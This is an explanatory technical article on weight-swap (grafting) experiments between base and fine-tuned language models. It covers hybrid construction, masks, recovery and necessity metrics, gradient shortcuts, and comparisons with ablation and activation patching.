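# Swapping weights between fine-tuned and base models to measure what each part contributes

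## What is swapped, and what is the swap meant to measure?

A weight swap is an experiment on two versions of a neural network, one from before a stage of training and one from after it. The researcher builds a third network with some weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the earlier version and the rest from the later one, then compares its test score with those of the two original versions. The purpose is to find out which weight changes account for the change in the model's behaviour.

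Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, copied weights from one small language model into another. The model receiving the weights was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with about 1.5 billion weights. The other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training the Qwen model further on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model, R1. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty problems from an American mathematics competition, the Qwen model scored 6.7% and the DeepSeek model 23.3%. Shao and Wu then replaced the attention output matrix in every layer of the Qwen model with the DeepSeek model's version. They changed nothing else and did no further training. The resulting model scored 20.0%, and its answers grew from 2,421 to 5,418 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one). Copying the attention query, key and value matrices instead gave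 a score of zero, and so did copying the MLP matrices. After the MLP swap, the model answered a problem about a walk by repeating phrases about walking speeds.

On thirty problems, these percentages amount to two, seven and six correct answers, so the case is a useful illustration of the procedure but weak evidence about reasoning.

### The two parent models

The *base model* is the network before the training stage under study, and the *fine-tuned model* is the network after it. "Base model" usually means a network that has only gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In a swap, the base model may have had further training as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the base of one of its distilled models, although that network had already learned to follow instructions. To isolate a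 late stage of training, a researcher uses the checkpoint (the saved file of weights) from just before that stage as the base.

Two kinds of training produce most of the fine-tuned models in this literature. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the responses they want, and each update makes those responses more probable. DeepSeek made its distilled models this way, using two to three passes over 800,000 samples. In reinforcement learning, the model typically generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them (for instance, by checking the final number in a mathematics problem), and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), R1-Zero came from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, R1 from a mixture of supervised and reinforcement stages, and the small distilled models from supervised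 training on R1's outputs. Shao and Wu's swap therefore involves weight changes from supervised fine-tuning, even though the reasoning style in the training data originated in reinforcement learning on a different network.

### The parts of a transformer

Both parents are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and most swaps follow its internal divisions. An *embedding* matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for each token of the input enters the *residual stream*, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write one layer as two additions, here in simplified notation:

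$$Z' = Z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(Z)), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = Z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'))$$

*Attention* moves information between positions. The query and key matrices each turn a position's vector into a shorter vector. The match between one position's query and an earlier position's key determines how much the earlier position contributes, and the value matrix determines what it contributes. The output matrix, the one in the opening example, maps the combined result back into the residual stream. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

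The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into many hidden units, or neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. In many recent models it has three matrices, called gate, up and down. *Normalisation* layers rescale the vector before attention and before the MLP. They have very few weights, but everything in the layer depends on the scale they set. An output head converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2, an older model still used in many experiments, uses the same matrix for the embeddings and the output head, so swapping its embeddings also swaps its output head.

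### Delta, mask and hybrid model

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the full list of base weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned ones. Their difference, weight by weight, is the *delta*:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The *mask* $m$ is a list of the same length with a 1 wherever the new network takes the fine-tuned value and a 0 wherever it takes the base value. The *hybrid model* is then

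$$\theta_{\text{hybrid}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The formula comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. Suppose a network had only three weights, with base values 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 and fine-tuned values 0.53, −0.20 and 0.04. The delta is 0.03, 0 and −0.06. A mask of 1, 1, 0 gives a hybrid with weights 0.53, −0.20 and 0.10. The second mask entry makes no difference, because training left that weight where it was. The third weight goes back to its pretrained value and not to zero, so whatever it did for the base model it can still do.

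A mask of all zeros returns the base model and a mask of all ones returns the fine-tuned model, which gives an easy check on the code. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) copies blocks from a donor network into a receiver and uses hashes of the parameters (short fingerprints of their exact values) to confirm that copying no blocks reproduces the receiver and that copying all twelve blocks and the embeddings reproduces the donor.

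Between those extremes, researchers have to choose how small a part to swap. Panigrahi and colleagues let the mask select individual weights. Shao and Wu moved one type of matrix across all layers. Sun and colleagues worked with single attention heads and single MLP neurons. What to copy for a single head is not always obvious, because in many recent models several heads share their key and value matrices, and copying one head's keys would change the others. They therefore copied only the query and output slices. A neuron was easier to define, as one column of the gate matrix, one column of the up matrix and one row of the down matrix.

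The name of a swap can leave out small choices about which parameters it covers. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and swapped the value and output matrices of its attention layers together. When they reset these matrices to their base values, they left the output bias (a constant that the layer adds) at its fine-tuned value. When they kept only these matrices fine-tuned, they kept both biases fine-tuned too. The two swaps are therefore not exact opposites, and they state this convention in the paper.

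The mask can also vary during a single run. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) choose the weights by token position. For example, the model might process a sentence about a film with fine-tuned weights at the actor's name and pretrained weights everywhere else. No single checkpoint corresponds to such a hybrid, though the formula holds at each position.

### One procedure, several names

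The names for the swap mostly reflect what each group wanted from it. Panigrahi and colleagues call it *grafting*, and Sun and colleagues call it *weight patching*. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) had a practical aim in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They combined layers from a model trained on English mathematics with layers from a model trained on, say, Swahili, to get a model that could do mathematics in Swahili. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, call it *transplantation*. Liao and colleagues distinguish *retention*, which keeps a chosen part of the delta and drops the rest, from *reversion*, which drops the chosen part and keeps the rest.

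"Model surgery" usually refers to edits whose goal is the changed model itself, whereas a swap experiment uses the changed model for measurement and may then discard it. *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for editing a small set of weights so that a model produces less toxic text or better resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) uses "tensor surgery" for any edit to a checkpoint file, even renaming layers.

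### Why the parents must be related

The subtraction in the delta only makes sense if every weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. Yoon and colleagues test for this explicitly, counting two matrices as compatible if they have the same name and shape. The base model Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version pass. Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, two successive releases in one family, also pass, but the later release adds both a longer context window and extra instruction training, so a successful swap between them provides little evidence about any one stage of training.

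For a swap to be informative, the two networks must arrange their weights in compatible ways, as well as having matrices of the same shape. The order of neurons inside an MLP is arbitrary. If neurons 5 and 9 trade places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. Similarly, applying the same rotation to the queries and keys in a plain attention layer leaves the attention scores unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starting points could therefore perform the same computation with very different weights, and a matrix copied from one would be close to noise in the other. People who want to merge such networks try to align their weights first. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes a method for doing this. In its tests on the language model DeBERTa, the loss (the error that training is meant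 to reduce) fell sharply when the first five layers were aligned.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 5 in the fine-tuned model normally still corresponds to neuron 5 in the base model. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether this alignment is good enough for swapping layers. Zhou joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and measured how much the late layers depended on the early layers they had trained with. If the dependence arose because the two models used different coordinate systems, correcting for the difference should have reduced it. Fitting the best rotation from one model's coordinates to the other's changed the average dependence from 1.609 to 1.615 logits (a logit is a model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability). A global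 rotation of coordinates therefore doesn't explain the dependence, though other kinds of mismatch could still contribute.

Common ancestry makes compatibility likely but doesn't guarantee it. Bandarkar and colleagues placed averaged layers as a buffer between the sections from their two models and found no significant benefit. They attribute this to their short fine-tuning, which left the internal representations close together, and conjecture that longer training or higher learning rates would make the buffer necessary. Shao and Wu found that in larger models, with about 7 billion weights, copying the attention output matrices no longer brought a notable gain on hard mathematics. They suspect that the normalisation layers of the two parents had diverged too far.

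A failed swap is therefore hard to interpret. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, copying a single part from donor to receiver made a statistically significant difference in only 2 of 360 comparisons. The paper's appendix does not take this as evidence that single blocks contribute nothing, because each copied block had to work with the receiver's coordinates and normalisation statistics.

### The question a swap answers

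Shao and Wu consider three possibilities for a new ability such as step-by-step reasoning. It might come from all of the altered weights jointly, it might come mainly from some identifiable part, or it might be an illusion produced by overfitting to the training data. A swap can help distinguish the first two by testing which weight changes produce the change in behaviour. People easily confuse this question with two others about the same pair of models.

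One of these questions is where the weights moved most, which takes only arithmetic on two files to answer. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights effectively unchanged, against 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. This is informative about training, and it rules out the unmoved weights as the source of the change. Among the weights that did move, how far a weight moved is a doubtful guide to its importance. Panigrahi and colleagues found that small sets of weights chosen for having moved furthest performed much worse in a graft than equally small sets chosen by optimising the graft's own performance. In Shao and Wu's 14- and 32-billion-weight models, the attention output matrices had moved at least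 twice as far as any other type, a clearer pattern than at 1.5 billion, yet the benefit of copying them had already vanished at 7 billion.

The other neighbouring question is which parts the finished model uses when it runs. The standard way to answer it is ablation, which disables a part and measures the damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) ablates only base checkpoints ("hybrid" in the title refers to a type of architecture, not to swaps). Removing a component can still do harm in that study, even though there is no fine-tuned model and therefore no delta. Likewise, if fine-tuning never changed an attention head that is essential for reading the prompt, deleting the head ruins the fine-tuned model, but swapping its weights changes nothing because the base and fine-tuned models have the same ones.

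Sun and colleagues say they swap weights to avoid the reverse error, in which a component can appear decisive during a run because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers. Activation patching, which overwrites a component's output with its output from another run, will flag such a component even if the training that mattered took place in earlier layers. Copying only the component's fine-tuned weights into the base model tests whether they contribute anything when the rest of the network has not been fine-tuned.

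The result of a swap always depends on the rest of the network. Part of the delta can be added alone to the base model or removed from the fine-tuned model. Liao and colleagues treat these as separate measurements because, after a removal, the remaining changes may support the same predictions.

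## How is a swap experiment run and scored?

The choice of two checkpoints for a swap experiment limits what the result can explain. When a developer releases only a base model and a finished assistant, the delta between them mixes every stage of post-training. Some developers also release a checkpoint after each stage. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used such releases to study how post-training changes a model's judgement of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. For OLMo 2 7B, for instance, the releases include the base model and checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (training to prefer the better of two answers) and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Laubrock scored all of them, found that the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning, and swapped weights between the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

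Scoring the parent models first also shows whether there is any change to locate. Laubrock gave the same models a second task, judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged all of these statements correctly, so Laubrock ran no swaps on those two models for this task.

### Choosing the unit

The unit is the smallest part that the experiment moves as a whole. It can be a single weight, an attention head, a type of matrix, a layer or a block of layers. Each unit can take its base or its fine-tuned values, so *n* units allow 2ⁿ hybrids. For the 32 layers of a typical 7-billion-weight model, that is more than four billion hybrids. No study tests them all, and most test only a small, regular selection.

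One common selection swaps each unit alone, which takes *n* hybrids for *n* units. Another swaps a growing block of layers. Laubrock used this second method, known as model stitching, taking the embeddings and first few layers from one checkpoint and everything above them from the other, then moving the boundary up through the network. Laubrock also exchanged only the attention parts, or only the MLP parts, of the layers below the boundary. Single-unit swaps and growing blocks can give different results for the same delta. If a skill depends on small changes in ten consecutive layers, swapping any one of them may have no measurable effect, while the growing block shows a steady rise in the score.

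Swapping smaller units locates an effect more precisely, but each unit's effect is closer to the noise in the test score, and there are many more units to test. There are too many single weights to test each one separately, so researchers use an optimiser to search for a good mask instead.

### Writing down the mask

The mask has to specify how to treat the biases, normalisation layers, embeddings, output head, and any matrices that several heads share, as well as the matrices under test.

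Published swap experiments treat normalisation layers differently. Laubrock swaps each attention block together with its normalisation layer. When Liao and colleagues keep only one component of CLIP fine-tuned, they reset all the normalisation layers they had trained to their base values. In their models, keeping only the fine-tuned normalisation layers recovered none of the gain from training. In a hybrid that kept only the attention value and output matrices fine-tuned, resetting the biases to base values lowered accuracy on a set of chart images from 82.18% to 81.92%, or two images in 780. These effects are small, but Liao and colleagues had trained only the last six blocks of the image network, for three to five passes over the data. Longer training could move the biases and normalisation weights further.

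When attention heads share key and value matrices, those matrices cannot be swapped for one head alone. Sun and colleagues left them out of their single-head swaps, so their results don't measure the effect of any changes fine-tuning made to those matrices. Researchers can include the shared matrices by swapping all the heads that use them as a group, but then they cannot separate the contributions of individual heads.

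The mask also determines whether reverting one group is equivalent to retaining the other. If it splits the whole delta into attention and MLP changes, reverting the attention changes produces exactly the same network as retaining the MLP changes. If the normalisation layers belong to neither group, the two hybrids differ, because those layers keep their fine-tuned values in the reversion but have base values in the retention. Liao and colleagues recommend stating the exact mask, including biases, and pairing every reversion with a clearly defined retention.

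### Building the hybrid and checking it

Once the mask is set, the researcher builds the hybrid by copying the selected fine-tuned values into the base model. Copying is safer than adding the delta to the base values, because addition at low numerical precision can introduce rounding errors. The researcher does not train the hybrid further, because training would let the untouched weights adapt to the new ones, and the score would then measure the adapted network instead of the original parts.

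Copying the weights is simple, but a mistake can go unnoticed because a checkpoint usually still loads and runs when the wrong matrices have been replaced. Barmina and colleagues built the BrainSurgery software to make such edits explicit and repeatable. The user writes a short plan that lists the input checkpoints, the operations and the output file. The user selects tensors (named arrays of weights) by matching patterns in their names, and can also select a slice of a tensor, which is necessary to swap a single head. The plan can include assertions that stop the run if a tensor is missing or has the wrong shape, and the software can log every edit it makes. One validation plan took 100 lines, while the equivalent hand-written code took 421.

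A researcher would build the hybrid from Shao and Wu's experiment this way by loading both checkpoints, writing a pattern that matches the attention output matrix in each layer, and copying the matching tensors from one checkpoint to the other. The software's comparison command then lists every tensor that differs between the hybrid and the base model. If the list includes anything besides attention output matrices, the pattern was too broad. This error is easy to make. For example, one pattern in the BrainSurgery paper matches all the attention projection weights in the model (query, key, value and output), but not the biases. MergeKit, a model-merging library that Sun and colleagues used for most of their merging baselines, also combines weights from several checkpoints.

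A correct file can still contain a model that works badly. Barmina and colleagues caution that their comparison establishes agreement with a reference checkpoint, not the quality of the model's output. Researchers therefore also check the model's behaviour. For example, in a related experiment that replaces attention patterns during a run instead of weights, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that a checkpoint given its own patterns reproduced its normal logits to four decimal places. The equivalent check for weights is to copy a model's own matrices into it with the same code and confirm that nothing changes.

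Laubrock checked the stitched models in three ways. At the two extreme positions of the boundary, where nearly all the weights come from one parent, the score stayed very close to that parent's in 15 of 16 cases. Laubrock also computed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, for every stitched model on 40 texts, because a model that can no longer predict text will fail any test, regardless of what the test measures. The third check used factual statements that both parents judged about equally well. A lower score on these would point to general damage, since the parents barely differed on the task.

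### Running the models on identical items

Both parents and every hybrid should answer the same questions in the same format. Chat models usually receive input in a template that puts special markers around each turn of the conversation, and a base model may never have learned to use it. If the fine-tuned model gets the template and the base model gets plain text, their scores differ partly because of the prompt. Laubrock gave both models the same plain prompt for the main comparisons and labelled comparisons across formats as confounded. However, people rarely use an assistant with a plain prompt, so the gap measured this way may not match the gap in ordinary use.

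The form of the answer can also distort the comparison. A base model may have the information needed to answer a question but continue the text with something other than an answer. Fine-tuned weights that only make it reply "True" or "False" would then appear to provide the ability to judge which is correct. Laubrock read the answer from the probabilities of the two permitted replies, averaged over both orders of the options. Conditions were excluded from statistical comparison when a model gave the two replies less than 30% of its total probability.

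Hardware can also affect scores slightly. Laubrock found that the same model's scores differed by up to 0.10 nats per item (a nat is a unit of log probability) between two types of graphics processor. Many swaps also have small effects, and Laubrock compared each layer-by-layer run only with unmodified models from the same run.

### Necessity cost and recovery

The basic results are the raw scores of the two parents and the hybrids, from which two further quantities are calculated. In the formulas below, $S$ is a score where higher is better, and $C$ is the chosen subset of the weights.

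The *necessity cost* is the score lost when the fine-tuned model has $C$ returned to base values:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = S(\text{fine-tuned}) - S(\text{fine-tuned, } C \text{ reverted})$$

*Recovery* is the share of the gap between the parents that $C$ closes when only $C$ has its fine-tuned values:

$$\mathrm{Rec}(C) = \frac{S(\text{base, } C \text{ retained}) - S(\text{base})}{S(\text{fine-tuned}) - S(\text{base})}$$

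Liao and colleagues use these definitions. The cost is in the units of the score, such as percentage points, and recovery is a fraction.

Suppose fine-tuning changed only a model's attention and MLP weights, and the four combinations of base and fine-tuned weights scored as follows on a test out of 100.

| | Base MLP weights | Fine-tuned MLP weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Base attention weights** | 40 | 70 |
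| **Fine-tuned attention weights** | 60 | 80 |

The fine-tuned model scores 80 and the base model scores 40, a gap of 40 points. Keeping only the attention changes raises the score from 40 to 60, so their recovery is 20/40 = 0.5. Reverting them leaves only the MLP changes and lowers the score from 80 to 70, so their necessity is 10 points. For the MLP changes, recovery is (70 − 40)/40 = 0.75 and necessity is 80 − 60 = 20 points.

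The two recoveries add up to 1.25, so they cannot be shares of a single total. The necessity losses add up to only 30 of the 40 points. Reporting from this table that the MLP "accounts for 75%" of the improvement would wrongly suggest that attention accounts for the remaining quarter.

Four models are enough to calculate every score here because the two groups cover the whole delta. The drop in score from reverting attention (its necessity), divided by the gap, is 10/40 = 0.25, which is one minus the MLP's recovery. With three or more groups, each reversion and each retention needs its own hybrid.

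### When the gap is small or the hybrid leaves the range

Recovery divides by the gap between the parents' scores, so it becomes unstable when fine-tuning barely changed the score. If the base model scores 40% on 500 questions and the fine-tuned model scores 42%, a hybrid at 41% has a recovery of 0.5 and one at 43% has a recovery of 1.5, though the two hybrids differ by only ten questions. Recovery is undefined if the parents have equal scores. If fine-tuning lowered the score, a hybrid that does better than the base model gets a negative recovery.

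Researchers usually require a minimum performance gap between the base and fine-tuned models before running the swaps. Liao and colleagues required fine-tuning to raise accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on the standard datasets. They replaced a dataset of pet photographs with one of satellite images because the base model already recognised pets too well.

Small gaps can also distort the score when results are averaged across prompts. Liao and colleagues average the scores over all test items and then divide, while Sun and colleagues divide for each prompt and then average the ratios. In an invented example, one prompt has a gap of 0.50 and a gain from the swap of 0.25, and another has a gap of 0.01 and a gain of 0.02. Their ratios are 0.5 and 2.0, which average 1.25, whereas pooling the prompts first gives 0.27/0.51, or about 0.53. The second prompt, on which the parents hardly differed,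 dominates the average of the ratios but has almost no influence on the pooled result. Averaging ratios gives every prompt equal weight, which may be what a researcher wants, but it requires a check for prompts with tiny gaps.

A recovery above 1 means that the hybrid beat the fine-tuned model, and a recovery below 0 means that it did worse than the base model. In a reversion, a negative necessity cost means that the hybrid beat the fine-tuned model. This can happen by chance. When Liao and colleagues reverted the attention value and output matrices in models from two further training runs on charts, accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, a difference of one or two images. The hybrid may also do better because it left out changes that were hurting this score, which is plausible whenever developers trained for several goals at once.

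Converted to recoveries, Shao and Wu's mathematics results are 0.80 for copying the attention output matrices and −0.40 for copying the query, key and value matrices, a swap that reduced the score to zero. Reporting the negative value as zero would make a swap that destroyed the model's ability look the same as one that had no effect. The test has thirty problems, so each additional correct answer raises the recovery by 0.2.

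Liao and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to estimate how far such chance differences could go. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, with repetition, score all the models on it, and recompute the cost and the recovery. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. A draw with many hard items lowers all the scores together, so using the same draw for every model cancels much of that shared variation in the differences. On the satellite images, retaining the attention value and output matrices raised accuracy from 46.95% to 91.05%, compared with 97.70% for the fine-tuned model. The recovery is 0.869, with an interval from 0.846 to 0.892.

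Items that share an origin need to be resampled together. In Laubrock's data, several AI-written texts could derive from one human original, so the bootstrap drew whole families of texts instead of single ones. Resampling items, whether singly or in families, does not capture variation between training runs. A second model fine-tuned from the same base with a different random seed might distribute its changes differently, and only repeating the training can show whether it does.

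### Choosing the score

How much a hybrid appears to recover can depend heavily on the score used. In the satellite-image example, recovery was 0.87 in accuracy, 0.82 in loss and 0.23 in margin. *Loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. Lower loss is better, so both differences in the recovery formula change sign and their ratio keeps its meaning. *Margin* is the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the strongest wrong one. An image counts as correct once its margin is above zero, but fine-tuning kept widening the margins well beyond that point. The hybrid got most of the images right, but by much smaller margins than the fine-tuned model.

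Reversion results are also sensitive to the choice of measure. When Liao and colleagues reverted the value and output matrices in their main chart model, accuracy remained at 98.46%, while the average margin fell from 7.576 to 6.057. Measured by accuracy alone, the necessity cost would have been zero. The lost margin may not matter to someone who only needs correct labels, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the weights contributed anything. Liao and colleagues advise reporting a continuous measure alongside accuracy.

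For a judgement with two possible answers, a researcher can also measure how well the model distinguishes the classes separately from its preference for one answer. Laubrock's measure, *d′*, depends only on how well the model's answer scores rank the items of one class above those of the other. It is zero for guessing and negative when the ranking is reversed. Its maximum depends on the number of items and is 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements. If a parent is at that maximum, recoveries are compressed and the measure can miss a little damage from the swap.

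Open-ended writing is harder to score because there is no single correct next word. Sun and colleagues studied instructions that a model has to obey throughout its answer, such as "write in capital letters only". Their main score measures how similar a hybrid's residual stream is to a direction they took to represent the instruction. They computed this direction by running the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaging the difference in the residual stream at a fixed layer and position. They then compared it with the hybrid's residual stream at the same layer and position. This score changes smoothly and needs no generated text, but a hybrid could come closer to the direction without obeying the instruction any better. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by adding the direction to the base model's residual stream and checking that its answers improved. Only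 six of the instruction types in their benchmark produced a direction strong enough to use.

The researchers also measured the final behaviour, using a program that checks whether each answer obeys the instruction. For later layers they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the hybrid's probabilities for the next token are from the fine-tuned model's. This measure treats the fine-tuned model as the standard, so a hybrid that improves on it scores worse than one that matches it.

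A person or another language model has to judge qualities such as tone or helpfulness. Barmina and colleagues did this in a simple form, reading continuations of 50 prompts to confirm that an edited and restored model still wrote coherently. A judge's ratings are noisier than an automatic check, and a judge who knows which model wrote which text may favour the expected result, so it is better to mix the texts and hide their origin.

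### A first-order shortcut for testing many units

Each hybrid must be run separately on the test prompts. This is manageable for layers, matrix types and even heads. Sun and colleagues tested every head of Llama-3.2-3B in about six and a half minutes on three consumer graphics cards. Testing every MLP neuron took 25 hours for the same model and about 20 days for a 13-billion-weight model. They therefore estimate the effect of each swap from gradients, which they can calculate for all the weights at once.

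Let $F(\theta)$ be the score as a function of the weights. For a unit $C$, let $\Delta_C$ be the delta with every entry outside $C$ set to zero. Giving the unit its fine-tuned values changes the score by $F(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_C) - F(\theta_{\text{base}})$. If $F$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion around the base weights gives

$$F(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_C) - F(\theta_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{p \in C} \Delta_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{p,q \in C} \Delta_p \Delta_q \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial \theta_p\, \partial \theta_q} + \dots$$

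with all derivatives taken at the base weights. The shortcut keeps the first sum and drops the rest:

$$\text{estimated effect of } C = \sum_{p \in C} \Delta_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as one weight increases, and the delta is how much training changed that weight. Their product estimates the weight's contribution. The estimate for a unit is the sum of these products over its weights, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Dividing that sum by the gap between the parents' scores gives an estimated recovery.

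The earlier network of three weights has deltas of 0.03, 0 and −0.06. If the derivatives are 2, 5 and −1, the estimate for all three together is 0.06 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.12. The second weight has the largest derivative, but it adds nothing to the estimate because training did not change it.

The saving comes from backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training. One forward and one backward pass per prompt give the derivatives for every weight, and the rest is multiplication and addition. Sun and colleagues compared this approximation with exact swaps of every neuron. The last column gives the overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons under the two methods, averaged over six tasks.

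| Model | Exact swaps | Gradient estimate | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

An overlap of 49% is far above chance, since these models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, but the estimate still missed about half of the neurons that exact swaps would have ranked highest. Sun and colleagues use the estimate to draw up a shortlist, then test its top candidates with exact swaps. The exact swaps remove false candidates but cannot restore a neuron that the estimate left out, which is a reason to make the shortlist longer than the final selection.

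The estimate is exact only if the score is linear in the weights all the way from their base values to their fine-tuned values. This is doubtful even for a single neuron in a transformer, because its activation is the product of a gate term and an up term. If training moves one term from 1 to 1.2 and the other from 1 to 1.3, their product rises by 0.56, while the first-order estimate is 0.50. If both terms move from 0 to 1, the product rises by 1, but the estimate is 0 because changing either term alone from 0 has no effect. So a neuron that was inactive in the base model and became important during fine-tuning can drop out of the ranking.

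The effects of swapping different units also don't simply add up, as they would if the score were linear. In the invented example, adding the attention and MLP effects to the starting score gives 40 + 20 + 30 = 90, but the actual score was 80. The difference of −10 is the interaction between the two swaps. Sun and colleagues observed a stronger departure from additivity among neurons in the earlier layers. Disabling a fairly small set of them could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Adding up one-neuron estimates would not predict such a threshold.

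The shortcut needs a smooth score, such as loss, margin or similarity to an internal direction. Accuracy doesn't work because a tiny change in the weights almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the derivative of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere.

For reversion, the same derivation starts from the fine-tuned weights. The estimated drop in score from reverting a unit (its necessity) is again the sum of delta times gradient, but the gradients come from the fine-tuned model and require a second set of backward passes. If a unit's two estimates differ greatly, the score is not linear between the parents, and the unit needs exact swaps in both directions.

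## How does a swap differ from ablation, activation patching and retraining?

Researchers can also measure what a part of a network contributes by disabling it (ablation), overwriting its output during a run (activation patching), or training the network again while holding the part fixed (retraining). Like a swap, each method compares the network's score with the part intact to its score with something else in its place. The results can disagree because the methods use different replacements. Ablation uses a zero or an average, activation patching uses an output from another run, and a swap uses an earlier set of weights. Retraining also uses earlier weights, but in a network that has learned to work around them.

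### Ablation also removes what pretraining contributed

*Zero ablation* sets the part's output to zero. Later layers may never have received a zero from that part during training, so the unfamiliar input can cause some of the damage. *Mean ablation* reduces this problem by substituting the part's average output over many prompts. *Random ablation* substitutes the part's output on an unrelated prompt, or a random vector of the same length. In every version, the part stops responding to the current prompt, and the model loses what the part learned both in pretraining and later.

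Reversion keeps the part running on its base weights. Suppose the part is a single matrix with input $x$. In the fine-tuned model its output is

$$W_{\text{ft}}\,x = W_{\text{base}}\,x + \Delta x$$

Zero ablation removes both terms on the right, while reversion removes only $\Delta x$. In the earlier three-weight network, training raised the first weight from 0.50 to 0.53. With an input of 1, zeroing that weight changes its output by 0.53, and reverting it changes the output by 0.03. The difference also matters in hybrid models. Grafting failed in the language model RoBERTa when Panigrahi and colleagues zeroed the unselected weights instead of giving them their pretrained values.

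The choice of replacement affects what an ablation measures. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. Their test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated name. It becomes negative early in pretraining, meaning the models prefer the repeated name. In the model with 160 million weights, the average score is −0.753 at step 2,000 and +3.790 at the end of training.

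In the 2.8-billion-weight version, the early checkpoint preferred the correct name on 29.7% of prompts. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of its early MLPs with outputs from matched prompts that repeated no name, this rose to 60.3%. When they used the mean of those outputs instead, it rose only to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The two ablations therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the early MLPs explain the wrong preference.

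A replacement can also add information. If a researcher overwrites a head's output with its output on a sentence about Alice, the new output may promote "Alice", and the extra name could cause an apparent improvement. To avoid this, Dahiya and Blondin averaged each head's output over many sentences with different names in both orders, all kept separate from the test set. They then replaced the outputs of heads they had selected on other prompts with these averages. In the official 160-million-weight model at step 2,000, this raised the score by 0.804, so these heads had been pushing the model away from the correct answer.

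### Resetting a layer to its starting weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) provide an early example of returning trained weights to previous values. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, they trained image classifiers from random weights, then replaced the weights of one layer without further training. In *re-initialisation*, the layer gets back its original random weights. In *re-randomisation*, it gets new random weights from the same distribution. Both sets are untrained, but the rest of the network began its training alongside the original set.

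One of their networks had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Re-randomising any layer reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Re-initialising the first layer also did serious damage, but re-initialising the later layers did little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a wide network the first layer can do most of the learning while the later ones act much like fixed random transformations. This would explain why the later layers still worked with their original random weights but not with new ones, since the other layers had learned to use the outputs of the original weights.

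The pattern depended on the architecture. In VGG networks, which stack convolutional layers one after another, only the lower layers were sensitive to re-initialisation. In ResNets, whose blocks add their results to a copy of their input, sensitive blocks appeared throughout the network. The blocks that tolerated re-initialisation also tolerated new random weights, possibly because the copied input carried most of the signal. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, resetting one block raised the error rate from 8.40% to 9.77% on average. This average leaves out the first block of each stage, where the image size changes. More blocks were sensitive in networks trained on ImageNet, a harder dataset.

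Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation in the MNIST network between how far a layer's weights had moved and how much resetting that layer reduced performance. They also found that layers which could be reset individually with little harm often could not be reset together. In a five-layer MNIST network, resetting every layer above the first destroyed much of the performance, while resetting alternate layers did little harm.

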